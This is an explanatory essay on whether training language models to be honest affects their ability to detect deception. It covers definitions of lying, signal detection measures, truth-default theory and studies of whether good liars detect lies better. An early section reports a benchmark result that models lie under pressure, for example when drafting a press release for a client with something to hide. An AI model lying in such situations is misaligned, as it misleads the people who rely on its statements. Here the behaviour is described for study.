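# Does Training Models to Be Honest Make Them Better or Worse at Detecting Deception?

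## What honesty, deception and lie detection mean, and how detection is measured

Lie detection means working out whether a speaker believes what they are saying. Psychologists usually study it by giving volunteers a mix of truthful and untruthful statements and asking them to judge each one. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now face the same task when they read messages from strangers, weigh disputed claims and act on requests that may be fraudulent. Developers also train these models to be honest. That training could plausibly make them better or worse at judging other people's honesty, but it is not yet known which.

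Honesty training could make a model easier to fool, because an agent that never deceives may lack the understanding of lies, or the suspicion, needed to spot one. It could also make a model harder to fool, because an agent that cares whether its own statements are true may also care whether the statements it hears are true.

Testing either conjecture requires defining its terms precisely. "Honest" can mean having an honest character or a record of correct answers, and "bad at spotting lies" can mean being poor at telling lies from truths or merely being inclined to believe what people say.

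### Honesty, accuracy, lies and deception

Honesty means saying what one believes and not trying to make others believe what one thinks is false. Accuracy means having true beliefs or giving correct answers. A doctor who sincerely passes on an outdated dosage is honest but inaccurate, and a swindler can be dishonest despite knowing the facts.

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out a traditional one. To lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner's statement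 is true, but he has still lied. Fact-checking often helps with lie detection, but a judge who relied on it alone would have called the prisoner honest and the doctor a liar.

Deception is broader than lying because it doesn't require a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She replies that the former boyfriend has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she was on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, an attempt to deceive by saying something true.

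In ordinary English, you deceive someone only if you succeed in convincing them. That usage would make research on detection awkward, since any attempt that a judge caught would not count as deception. Psychologists therefore tend to define deception by the attempt. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, use a common definition from the psychologist Aldert Vrij, on which deception is "a successful or unsuccessful deliberate attempt" to create in someone a belief that the communicator considers untrue. This definition is more useful here because a detector has to detect the attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

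These words need care when applied to machines, whether the machine is the speaker or the listener. Under the traditional definition of lying, the liar must address someone he believes is a person, so a fraudster who types a false story into what he believes is a machine has not lied to it. The traditional definition of deception doesn't have this restriction, so anything that can have beliefs can be deceived.

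People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition. It counts as a model's belief the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions. It then puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press release for a client with something to hide. It scores a lie if the model contradicts its earlier answer, and separately scores an inaccuracy if the earlier answer was wrong. The scenarios are written so that a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, but the benchmark does not check each case for an intention to mislead.

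Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match in order), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A high score on a test of factual answers is therefore no evidence of honesty, although developers have sometimes presented it as such.

### Propensity and ability

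Propensity to lie is how often someone lies, and ability to lie is how well they do it when they try. A detective who almost never lies may still have learned what makes a cover story convincing from twenty years of listening to fraudsters, and could tell one if a case demanded it. Her propensity to lie is close to zero, but her ability is high. A habitual liar whom nobody believes has the opposite profile.

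Ren and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI systems, between a model's tendencies under given conditions and its knowledge and skills. This matters for the first conjecture because honesty training aims to change a model's propensities, so that it stops saying things it takes to be false. The training would make the model gullible only if it also removed some of the model's understanding of lies or made it more trusting. The detective example shows that neither effect follows from honesty alone, but only experiments can show whether either occurs in practice.

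Telling lies from truths is also an ability, and a person might have it without being good at lying. The inclination to believe is a tendency rather than a skill. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* describes it as the baseline likelihood of relying on another agent, given comparable evidence about that agent's trustworthiness. The condition of comparable evidence matters because two people can see the same signs of dishonesty in a salesman and still differ in whether they buy.

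### Three ways of being fooled

Suppose the salesman says a used car has never been in a crash, which he knows is false. One buyer suspects nothing. Another notices that one door has newer paint than the rest of the car and asks about it. The salesman blames a runaway shopping trolley, and the buyer believes him. A third buyer notices the paint and doesn't believe the trolley story, but buys the car anyway because the salesman is his brother-in-law.

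All three bought the same bad car, but only the first failed to notice the lie. The second noticed it but failed to resist the salesman's persuasion. The third was never deceived about the car and went along because challenging the seller wasn't worth the trouble to him.

The line between not noticing a lie and going along with it may be less clear than it looks in the example. ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) propose that people can accurately register a lie without being conscious of it, and that they become aware of it when being deceived would harm them more than showing distrust would. If so, some people who sincerely report having noticed nothing did register the lie unconsciously.

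An experimenter can distinguish between the three explanations by asking the buyer for a private verdict twice. His answer straight after the first claim shows whether he noticed the falsehood, and his answer after the sales talk shows whether the talk changed his mind. What he then does shows whether he acts on his verdict. This method is fairly easy to use with language models, since a researcher can ask a model a neutral question at any point and compare the answer with what the model tells the user. A study that records only the final reply, and finds that the model accepted a falsehood, can't distinguish between the three explanations.

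### Sensitivity and response bias

Even a private verdict of "lie" or "truth" depends on both how well the judge can tell lies from truths and how inclined the judge is to answer "lie". The standard tool for separating the two is signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the central idea to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated a sensation, such as the felt heaviness of a weight, as a noisy measurement that varies from one occasion to the next, so that a light weight occasionally feels heavier than a heavy one.

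In lie detection, the noisy quantity is how much suspicion a statement arouses in the judge. Lies arouse more on average, but the ranges overlap, since a nervous truth-teller can seem shifty and a practised liar can seem sincere. The judge has to draw a line somewhere, known as the criterion, and call everything above it a lie. The verdicts then depend on the judge's sensitivity, which is how far apart lies and truths are on the judge's scale of suspicion, and on response bias, which is where the judge puts the line. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example that instructions to jurors about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" change how willing they are to convict but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

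Both quantities come from two observable numbers. Let H be the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and F the share of truths that the judge wrongly calls lies. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, counted in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. A share of 50% is at the middle, so its z is 0. A share of 84% is about one standard deviation above the middle and 16% is about one below, so their z values are about +1 and −1. The first formula, for sensitivity, therefore measures how far apart lies and truths appear to the judge. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell them apart. The second formula gives the position of the line, which is how much suspicion the judge needs before saying "lie". A c of 0 means that the judge favors neither answer. A positive c means that the judge needs a lot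 of suspicion to say "lie" and so leans towards "true".

(Readers who go to the literature should watch the sign. Wright and colleagues describe a negative c as a lean towards "true", but with their formula it has to be the reverse, and their data agree with the formula. Their judges called only 46.7% of statements truthful, and the average c was −0.086. When Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, ran a similar experiment, judges called 52.5% of statements truthful and the average c was +0.065.)

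In an invented example, two judges each hear 100 lies and 100 truths. Judge A labels 70 of the lies and 30 of the truths as lies, so H is 0.70, F is 0.30, d′ is about 1.05 and c is 0. Judge B, who is more trusting, labels 50 of the lies and 15 of the truths as lies, which gives a d′ of about 1.04 and a c of about 0.52.

B misses 50 lies and A misses 30, but B discriminates as well as A does. B misses more because she needs stronger evidence before she calls something a lie. She also accuses half as many honest people, and her accusations are right more often (50 times in 65, against 70 in 100). Counting only the missed lies would wrongly suggest that B is a much worse detector.

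The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor measure of this. With equal numbers of lies and truths, A gets 70% right and B gets 67.5%. If only one statement in ten were a lie, A would still get 70% right, but B would get 81.5%. The ranking reverses even though neither judge has changed. Wixted gives a starker example from memory research, in which two participants with identical sensitivity score 84% and 74%.

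Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is unaffected by bias only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both lies and truths, with the same spread in each. The assumption of equal spread is often doubtful. It can be tested with graded ratings, such as answers to "how likely is it, from 1 to 6, that this person is lying?", but not with yes-or-no verdicts.

Ratings also allow a measure that needs no fixed cut-off. The researcher plots H against F for every possible cut-off and takes the area under the resulting curve, known as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the judge finds a randomly chosen lie more suspicious than a randomly chosen truth. As Hanley and McNeil explain, it runs from 0.5 for no apparent accuracy to 1 for perfect accuracy. Under the bell-curve assumptions, it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ reverses z, turning a distance back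 into a share. It is about 0.77 for both A and B.

AUROC suits automatic detectors, which usually output a score. But it measures only how well the scores rank lies above truths. A system with an AUROC of 0.95 could still accept every lie if its cut-off were too high or if it didn't act on the score.

### Two meanings of "worse at detecting deception"

A third judge, D, catches 50 lies in 100, as B does, but he also accuses 30 truth-tellers.

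| Judge | H | F | d′ | c | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

B and D both miss half the lies, but they need different remedies. If B were stricter, she could catch 70 lies in 100 while accusing about 30 honest people, as A does. D would have to accuse 50 honest people to catch 70 lies, so changing how strict he is would not help him much. He needs better evidence or a better understanding of it.

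In practice, an intervention can change people's bias towards answering "deceit" without changing their ability to tell lies from truths. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, applied signal detection theory to the effects of training and prior experience on judgements of deceit, with police investigators in mind. Neither improved discrimination, but both appeared to make people more inclined to answer "deceit". An investigator with that training would catch more liars but also accuse more innocent people, and might well feel that the training had worked.

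The claim that honesty training makes a model worse at detecting deception could mean that the model's sensitivity falls, for example because it understands less about how lies work, or that the model becomes more trusting. Showing a fall in sensitivity requires measuring d′ or AUROC on a mixture of lies and truths, before and after the training. A rise in c on the same mixture would be evidence that the model has become more trusting, but c would also rise if the model were merely reluctant to accuse anyone. A test made up entirely of lies cannot establish either change, because a model that called every statement a lie would get a perfect score.

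## Why people believe by default, and how the share of lies sets their accuracy

Most of what people tell each other in ordinary life is true, so someone who believed every statement would be right much more often than someone who believed none. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, built truth-default theory around this asymmetry. His *Deception and Deception Detection* describes default belief as highly adaptive because it lets people communicate efficiently, even though they occasionally fall for a lie.

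### Belief without a decision

The theory starts with a listener who isn't judging honesty. Suppose a colleague says he missed Monday's meeting because his train broke down. Most people who hear this think about trains, or about what he missed, and the possibility that he is lying never occurs to them. This truth-default differs from truth bias, which is a tendency to judge statements honest and can appear even when an experimenter asks for a verdict on every statement. A 2019 study by Clare and Levine, listed in Levine's *Vita* (2025), reports that people seldom assess honesty unless prompted.

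Listeners become suspicious only when something triggers their suspicion. The colleague may have an obvious motive to lie, look shifty, or say something the listener knows to be false, or someone else may have warned the listener about him. If the trigger is strong enough to cross a threshold, the listener starts looking for evidence, perhaps by checking whether any trains broke down on Monday. If the evidence is good enough, the listener concludes that he lied, and otherwise goes back to believing him. So a lie can succeed either because the listener never became suspicious or because the listener didn't find enough evidence.

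Levine also argues that people seldom catch liars by watching them and usually find out later, from someone else, from physical evidence such as a receipt, or from a confession. *Deception detection research*, a review by the philosopher Peter Graham, describes the main study behind this claim. In 2002, Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 students to recall the last time someone had lied to them and how they had found out. Information from third parties accounted for 32% of the discoveries, a combination of methods for 31%, physical evidence for 18%, confessions for 14% and the liar's behavior for 2%. Only three of the lies were discovered from how the liar spoke or acted while telling them.

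The students were not a random sample, and they could report only lies they had found out about. Someone who sensed a lie but never confirmed it might not have mentioned it. Still, Sanchez lists four later replications. In one of them, which Graham describes, 22 Spanish police officers and 22 members of the public gave much the same account of how they had discovered lies. Yet when the researchers asked how lies can be detected in general, both groups named behavior more than twice as often as everything else, despite their own experience.

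Good questions can produce evidence during an interview. In Levine's laboratory, students play a trivia game for money with a partner who secretly works for the researchers. The experimenter leaves the answers within easy reach and goes out of the room, and the partner suggests cheating. An interviewer later asks the students on camera whether anyone cheated. Some of the cheats confess and others lie, and the researchers know which is which. *To Catch a Liar* (2009), an article for the National Communication Association, compares two follow-up questions. People watching the tapes were right 50% of the time or less after the interviewer asked "Why should I believe you?", but 70% of the time when the interviewer instead asked what the partner was going to say. Lying cheats have to guess the answer to that question, while honest players know it, so the viewers had better evidence, though presumably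 no more skill.

### Why the default pays

In *When to believe lies*, an essay for the magazine IAI, Levine imagines a world in which nobody could presume honesty. People would have to check every piece of information before using it, and they would get bogged down in uncertainty. This shows that some trust is necessary, but how much is wise depends on how often people lie.

Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, in line with the popular claim that people lie once or twice a day. But 60% of respondents reported no lies, while about 5% reported half of the total and the top 1% reported 23%. Serota and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed older diary studies, and Levine and others have since reported it in samples from five continents.

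These figures are self-reported, and some respondents may not have answered truthfully. Asking about a single day also makes people look more honest than they are. In a follow-up survey of students, 29% reported no lies in the past day, but 92% admitted to at least one in the past week. So most people seldom lie, but very few never do. The surveys also can't show what share of statements are lies, because they didn't count true statements. The closest estimate comes from a 1996 diary study by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, in which members of the public told about one lie for every five social interactions and students about one for every three. The share of statements that were lies would be lower, since a conversation usually contains many statements.

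Because a small number of people tell a large share of the lies, believing by default works well with most people and badly with a few. Almost nothing a typical friend says is a lie, but someone doing business with a prolific liar may be lied to very often without knowing it. Graham adds that people who look honest learn that they can get away with lying, while people who blush and stammer learn not to try. If so, the people who lie most are also among the hardest to catch by watching them.

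### How well people judge strangers

When people are asked to judge whether someone is lying, they do only slightly better than chance. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 people judged statements from 4,435 speakers. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 strangers from messages lasting a little under a minute. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, half of the messages were lies. Bond and DePaulo left out studies that trained the judges, gave them aids such as a polygraph, or let them judge people they already knew, so their results apply to judging strangers in real time with little to go on besides the message. Levine would expect people to do badly under these conditions.

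The judges were right 54% of the time on average, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Levine calls this gap the veracity effect. It follows from truth bias, since someone who leans towards answering "true" will be right more often about truths than about lies.

Bond and DePaulo estimate that average accuracy varies little between studies, with a standard deviation of only about 4.5 percentage points once chance variation is set aside. Mean sensitivity was very low, with a d′ of 0.24, compared with about 1.05 for the invented judges A and B in the previous section. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to misjudge more of the truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differed mostly in how readily judges said "lie", and much less in how well they told lies from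 truths.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines the same data using truth-default theory. It focuses on truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of using equal numbers of truths and lies, as nearly all experiments do. This split matters because the 54% figure averages people's accuracy on truths with their quite different accuracy on lies, in a proportion the experimenters chose.

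People are poor at detecting lies partly because liars give few useful cues. When DePaulo and colleagues reviewed the evidence on 158 possible cues in 2003, they found that most had no relation to deception. Eye contact was one of these, although 64% of respondents in a survey covering 75 countries said, without prompting, that liars avert their gaze. The cues that did have a relation were mostly weak. A slightly higher voice may be one of them, but Graham compares relying on such a cue to guessing people's sex from their height. Men are taller on average, but the taller of two people may still be a woman.

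Truth-tellers with a strong motive to be believed, such as innocent suspects, can also look like liars. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers with this motive looked less honest to people who could see them, whether or not they were lying.

Some critics object that laboratory lies are too trivial to produce visible guilt or fear. Levine's cheating game partly answers this objection, since the cheats chose to lie and believed they might be in real trouble. Judges in one study still recognised only 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the dishonest ones. They were right about 95% of the true confessions but only 12% of the false ones, which the researchers had to ask innocent players to record. The judges were probably relying on what the speakers said rather than how they looked, since few people confess to something they haven't done.

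The evidence suggests that liars differ more in how detectable they are than judges differ in skill. Police officers and other professionals do no better than students on average, though averages can hide a few gifted individuals. Graham describes how Levine sorted his tapes by whether each speaker's manner matched the truth, choosing extreme cases. Judges did very well with nervous liars and confident truth-tellers, and very badly with confident liars and nervous truth-tellers.

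Average accuracy may be 54% rather than 50% because, as Levine argues, a small minority of people are terrible liars whom almost everyone catches. A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Judges wrongly call 39% of truths lies. If they also called 39% of ordinary lies lies, only about 13% of liars would need to give themselves away completely for the overall share of lies caught to reach 47%. A faint cue in every liar's behavior would produce the same average, so the calculation cannot show that Levine is right. Either way, it will be hard to tell whether honest people are worse judges of lies, because the differences between judges are likely to be small and the choice of speakers can easily outweigh them.

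### What the share of lies does to accuracy

In 2001, Park and Levine proposed a simple model of how accuracy depends on the base rate:

accuracy = P(truth) × truth accuracy + P(lie) × lie accuracy

P(truth) and P(lie) are the shares of statements that are true and that are lies. The formula is a weighted average, so it is true by arithmetic. The empirical claim is that accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies each stay roughly the same when the share of lies changes. If they do, a plot of overall accuracy against the share of truths is a straight line whose slope is truth accuracy minus lie accuracy. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, the line runs from 47% when every statement is a lie to 61% when every statement is true.

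Experiments support the model. In a formal test that Levine and colleagues published in 2006, accuracy rose with the share of honest messages, as predicted. A listener who can talk back might pick up more than someone watching a tape, so *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) varied that share in three experiments with live interaction, involving 120, 205 and 243 people. Accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages in all three, with an average correlation of 0.61. The effect held for participants and observers, and for acquaintances and strangers.

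If we assume that 10% of statements are lies, which is probably closer to ordinary life than 50%, then 1,000 statements include 900 truths and 100 lies. An average judge from Bond and DePaulo's studies would correctly believe 549 of the truths and catch 47 of the lies, for an overall accuracy of about 60%. This is higher than 54%, even though the judge is no more skilled.

Of the 398 statements the judge calls lies, 47 are lies and 351 are true, so only about 12% of its accusations are right. Calling statements lies at random would be right 10% of the time. The judge's "true" verdicts are right 91% of the time, but 90% of all the statements are true.

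People presumably accuse each other of lying much less often in daily life than Bond and DePaulo's judges did, because the judges knew they were looking for lies, which itself triggers suspicion. On Levine's theory, someone who heard the same 1,000 statements over a month of ordinary conversation would never question most of them. That person would be right about nearly all the truths and miss nearly all the lies, for an overall accuracy close to 90%.

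The same arithmetic shows when being more trusting makes a judge more accurate. Judge A, as before, catches 70% of lies and wrongly accuses 30% of truth-tellers. Judge B, who is more trusting, catches 50% of lies and wrongly accuses 15% of truth-tellers.

| Share of lies | Average person | Judge A | Judge B | Someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 70% | 81.5% | 90% |
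| 50% | 54% | 70% | 67.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 70% | 53.5% | 10% |

A's accuracy is the same whatever the share of lies, because A judges lies and truths equally well. B is more accurate than A as long as lies make up less than about 43% of statements, and less accurate beyond that.

At a base rate of 10%, the most accurate person in the table is the one who believes everything and never catches a lie. Overall accuracy counts a missed lie and a false accusation as equally bad, though they rarely are. In 1,000 statements with 100 lies, B misses 20 more lies than A does, but falsely accuses 135 people where A accuses 270. B's trust is therefore the better policy unless a missed lie does more than about seven times as much harm as a false accusation. It rarely would among neighbors, but it easily could when a bank clerk's customer is about to wire her savings to a stranger, since a false alarm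 takes a few minutes and a missed fraud could take everything she has.

### A default or an informed guess?

The psychologist Chris Street proposes a rival to Levine's theory in *ALIED* (2015), short for "adaptive lie detector". He argues that people use whatever information seems most helpful, rather than having a built-in default to believe. When they have good evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession or a telling detail, they rely on it. When that evidence is poor, as it usually is, they make an informed guess from general knowledge, such as knowing that most people tell the truth or that salespeople often exaggerate. Truth bias would then result from sensible guessing in a mostly honest world.

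Street argues that this explains some findings that a fixed default does not. Police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to judge them to be lying. People who expect deception can disbelieve as quickly and easily as others believe. When experimenters let people answer "unsure", truth bias shrinks, which suggests that some "true" verdicts were guesses by people who had to choose. A related set of four experiments, *The Source of the Truth Bias*, tested whether people believe by a quick rule of thumb and become more skeptical when they have time to think. The decline in truth bias was unrelated to how much time they had.

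One experiment that Street discusses poses a problem for his account. In that study, knowing whether a speaker had an incentive to lie revealed whether the speaker was lying, and people who had this information were almost perfectly accurate. When they could also see the speaker's behavior, they gave it some weight and their accuracy fell to just under 80%. People who always relied on the best evidence would have ignored the behavior. Street replies that his theory is about the trade-off between specific and general information and doesn't cover how people choose among specific clues. That is a fair reply, but it means the theory leaves out a large part of lie detection.

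The two theories make different predictions about settings where people expect lies. Street predicts that the Park-Levine line will reverse there, with accuracy rising as lies become more common, as long as the specific evidence is weak. Suppose suspicious judges recognise 61% of lies but only 47% of truths, the mirror image of the usual figures. Their accuracy would be about 48% when a tenth of statements are lies and 60% when nine-tenths are. Street argues that truth-default theory implies that accuracy falls as lies become more common, whatever people expect.

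Levine can reply that a setting full of known liars is a trigger, and that once a trigger has ended the default, his theory allows people to lean towards disbelief. Street objects that this makes the theory too flexible, because its list of triggers is open-ended and anything that comes before a verdict of "lie" can count as one. Levine maintains that researchers have tested and replicated all of the theory's major claims. The two have since set out their agreements and differences together in *Lie–truth judgments* (2024).

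A reversed line would rule out a default that never shifts, but people could still have a default that certain triggers end. A better test would improve the specific evidence in small steps and track how much people still rely on their general expectations. Street predicts that this reliance would decline gradually. If the default ends at a threshold, reliance should change little at first and then drop suddenly. Researchers would have to look at each person separately, because a group average could decline smoothly even if each person switched abruptly at a different threshold.

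Studying what people think before anyone asks them about honesty would also help. An experimenter who asks "is this a lie?" has already raised the possibility of deception, so the answer is little evidence of whether the listener would have considered it unprompted. Levine's theory explains why people so rarely wonder whether they are being lied to, but Street's may well better explain how they decide when someone asks them.

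## Are good liars better lie detectors?

The saying "you can't kid a kidder" expresses a common belief that people who deceive well are hard to deceive. The FBI acted on a similar belief when it took on Frank Abagnale, a notorious con artist, as a consultant on financial fraud. One reason the belief might be true is that lying and detecting lies draw on a single skill, which psychologists call a deception-general ability. If so, an agent that is bad at lying should also be bad at detecting lies.

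### Measuring both skills in one game

*You can't kid a kidder* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2012) tested this with a game called the Deceptive Interaction Task. The 51 adult players sat in circles of five or six strangers. Each player first agreed or disagreed with ten statements, such as "Smoking should be banned in all public places", so that the researchers had a record of their real opinions. The players then took turns to pick up a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or tell the truth. The player with the card spent about 20 seconds arguing for their real opinion or its opposite, and each of the others marked what they heard as true or false. Each player lied on half of their turns. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

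Wright and colleagues scored the judges with d′, the measure of sensitivity described earlier, and then applied the same formula to the speakers. For a speaker, H is the share of his lies that the others called lies, and F is the share of his truths that they called lies. The result is the speaker's detectability, or how well other people can tell his lies from his truths, so a good liar has a low score.

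Two speakers with the same detectability can differ in how often their lies are believed. Suppose the other players believe 80% of what one speaker tells them and 50% of what another tells them, whether or not it is true. Both speakers have a detectability of zero, but the first gets away with more of his lies because he has an honest manner. *Personality traits of a good liar*, a review by Semrad, Scott-Parker and Nagel, suggests that such a manner may be much of what makes a good liar in practice. The game scores this manner separately, as credibility, so the findings below concern a narrower skill than being believed.

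Critics of laboratory research object that someone who lies on instruction is only following orders. In a later review, Wright and colleagues reply that people can't always choose when to lie in ordinary life either, since a job or family may demand it. They add that volunteers who could choose might tell only the lies they felt confident about. The players also reported more guilt, anxiety and mental effort when lying than when telling the truth, so the lies meant something to them. The instructions also help in studying whether honesty makes people gullible. Because everyone had to lie equally often, the scores reflect how well people lie, not how often they choose to.

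### A link that appears in some studies

The better judges in the 2012 study also tended to be harder to catch, with a correlation of −0.35 between detection and detectability. When Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 75 new players, the correlation was −0.47, which means that differences in one skill statistically account for about 22% of the differences in the other.

Yet the players in 2015 averaged only 51.5% correct, which is not reliably better than guessing and slightly below the usual 54%. This doesn't rule out a real correlation, because an average near 50% can hide differences between people. Each player judged 64 statements. If everyone had guessed, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 6 percentage points, but it was 9.4. So some players probably did better than guessing, although part of the extra spread may be because some groups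 had speakers who were easier to read.

Another problem is that the group design can produce a correlation between detection and detectability even when everyone is equally good at judging. Suppose there are ten groups of five people, all equally skilled judges, with exactly one terrible liar in each group. The other four members easily score points by judging him. He can't judge himself, so he misses those points and gets the lowest detection score in his group. Luck aside, the correlation would be −1.

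If groups are random, some will have two terrible liars and others none. These differences cancel out on average, but they still make the correlation less stable than it would be among 50 unrelated people. In the extreme case where only the speakers differ in skill, such a study is about as informative as one with half as many independent participants. On that assumption, the 2015 correlation would still be hard to attribute to chance, but the 2012 one could plausibly be due to it.

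Other researchers have had mixed results. Wright and colleagues cite two older studies, from 1979 and 1986, that found no reliable link between lying and detecting lies, although the later one came close to finding one. In the 1979 study, 40 students talked on camera about people they liked and disliked, sometimes hiding their feelings, and later returned to judge a tape of someone else (described in Turi, 2025, *Dark Personality and Interpersonal Deception in Prison*). Neither study involved live interaction, so Wright and colleagues suggest that whatever skill links the two abilities may work best when people can interact.

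That explanation became less convincing when Semrad, Scott-Parker and Vanags (2022), in *DeceIT and Personality*, found no link between the ability to lie and the ability to detect lies among 84 Australian students playing a deception game. They concluded that the two are separate skills.

The most recent test, published in 2025 by Andreea Turi, Mircea Zloteanu and others, compared 60 members of the public with 80 inmates of a Romanian maximum-security prison, where Turi works in the rehabilitation department. Participants sat in groups of six and made ten statements each. The correlation between detection and detectability was −0.28 among the public, which Turi calls weak evidence for a general ability, and 0.04 among the prisoners. These figures come from the prepublication manuscript, as reported in her doctoral thesis.

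| Study | Participants | Correlation of detection with detectability | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, 2012 | 51 adults | −0.35 | −0.57 to −0.08 |
| Wright and colleagues, 2015 | 75 adults | −0.47 | −0.63 to −0.27 |
| Semrad and colleagues, 2022 | 84 students | no link found | |
| Turi, 2025 | 60 members of the public | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.02 |
| Turi, 2025 | 80 prisoners | 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.27 |

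The intervals for 2012 and 2015 are probably too narrow, because they come from a standard formula that treats the players as independent. Turi's analysis used a statistical model meant to account for the game's design.

Prison may weaken the link, but the study is too small to establish that it does. In *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals*, Dolan (2025) quotes Turi and her colleague Laura Visu-Petra as saying that the link "appears to be highly context-dependent". But the intervals for prisoners and the public overlap, and a direct comparison of the two correlations falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The groups also differed in more than imprisonment. For example, all the members of the public wore face masks because of the pandemic, while 37 of the prisoners did not.

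Together, the studies make a modest link plausible, at least among ordinary adults playing this game. The strongest results come from the team that proposed the idea, and the one partial replication elsewhere is weaker.

### People who approve of lying

In the 2015 study, Wright and colleagues also asked the players how acceptable they found lying as a way to achieve personal goals. Those who found it more acceptable were better liars (a correlation of −0.245 with detectability), but they were no better at detecting lies (−0.022) and no more suspicious (a correlation of 0.038 with response bias).

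This contrast matters because honest and dishonest people differ partly in their attitude to lying. If a relaxed attitude to lying made people better at spotting it, honest people would be at a disadvantage. These results show no sign of that, but they aren't strong evidence against it, because with 75 people the true correlation between approval and detection could be as high as about 0.2. The link between lying well and detecting lies is also uncertain. Wright and colleagues examined 20 correlations between the players' traits and their performance and found two that were statistically significant, when one would be expected by chance.

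In the game, people who scored high on self-deception were also less credible overall and less confident when they lied. This doesn't fit the biologist Robert Trivers's argument that people evolved to deceive themselves because someone who believes his own lie won't show signs of lying.

Wright and colleagues also measured the Dark Triad, three personality traits that psychologists associate with manipulating others: Machiavellianism (a cynical, calculating approach to other people), narcissism and psychopathy. They measured these at the levels found in the general population. None of the traits predicted how well people lied or detected lies. The strongest correlation with detection was −0.145, for narcissism. Wright and colleagues calculate that a correlation of that size would need 191 participants to reach significance, and it would then mean that more narcissistic people were worse at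 detecting lies.

Other research on these traits mostly agrees. Semrad and Scott-Parker (2020), in *Police, personality and the ability to deceive*, tested 50 Australian police recruits and found no relation between the Dark Triad and skill at lying. In 1981, Florence Geis and Ton Moon compared people high and low in Machiavellianism as they denied knowing about a theft, some truthfully and some not. Judges believed the lies of the high scorers more often, but the high scorers were no better at detecting lies. Turi's review of 18 publications on the Dark Triad and deception lists a few exceptions, but they don't form a clear pattern. In one study of videotaped public appeals about missing people, men with more of one kind of psychopathy were better at spotting the false appeals, and women with more of it were worse.

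In a 2019 study of 205 people that Turi includes, those who scored higher on narcissism or psychopathy rated themselves as slightly better at detecting lies. This may be one reason why people still believe that expert liars can detect anyone's lies.

Prisoners with more deceptive traits tended to be worse at detecting lies. Deceitfulness, which Turi measured as a willingness to use illicit or deceptive means for selfish ends, had a correlation of −0.22 with lie detection. Callousness, sadism, a sense of entitlement and approval of lying (−0.18) had weaker negative correlations. Approval of lying was not reliably related to how well the prisoners lied.

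In the thesis, the correlation between deceitfulness and lie detection was −0.22 among both prisoners and the public, and the correlations for the other traits differed between the groups by only 0.01 or 0.02. These figures don't support so sharp a distinction as the researchers' conclusion, reported by Dolan, that these traits matter in prison but not in the community. The results met the researchers' threshold for significance only among the prisoners, but that isn't evidence that the relationship is absent among the public.

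It is unclear why deceitful people might be worse judges. Visu-Petra and Turi suggest that hostility and poor emotional awareness make it harder to read other people. Prisoners who were more physically aggressive, or who had trouble identifying and describing their own feelings, also did worse at detecting lies (both −0.26). Deceitful people may also assume others are like them and so see lies where there are none, although both groups in the study leaned towards believing.

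### Practice or shared knowledge

If the link between lying and detecting is real, it could come from practice. Someone who lies a lot may learn what gives liars away and then notice it in others. The 1986 study offers a little experimental support for this. People who started as speakers later read other people's messages more accurately than people who started as judges. But a single session is not much practice, and speaking first may instead have made the task easier to understand.

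Wright and colleagues think people who approve of lying are better at it because they get more practice. Approval of lying had no significant relation to how guilty or anxious the players felt, so the results don't support the alternative explanation that such people feel less guilt and therefore show fewer signs of it. If practice at lying also improved detection, approval should correlate weakly with detection too. Multiplying the two known correlations (0.245 × 0.471) gives an expected correlation of about 0.12. The observed correlation was close to zero, but a sample of 75 is too small to distinguish the two reliably.

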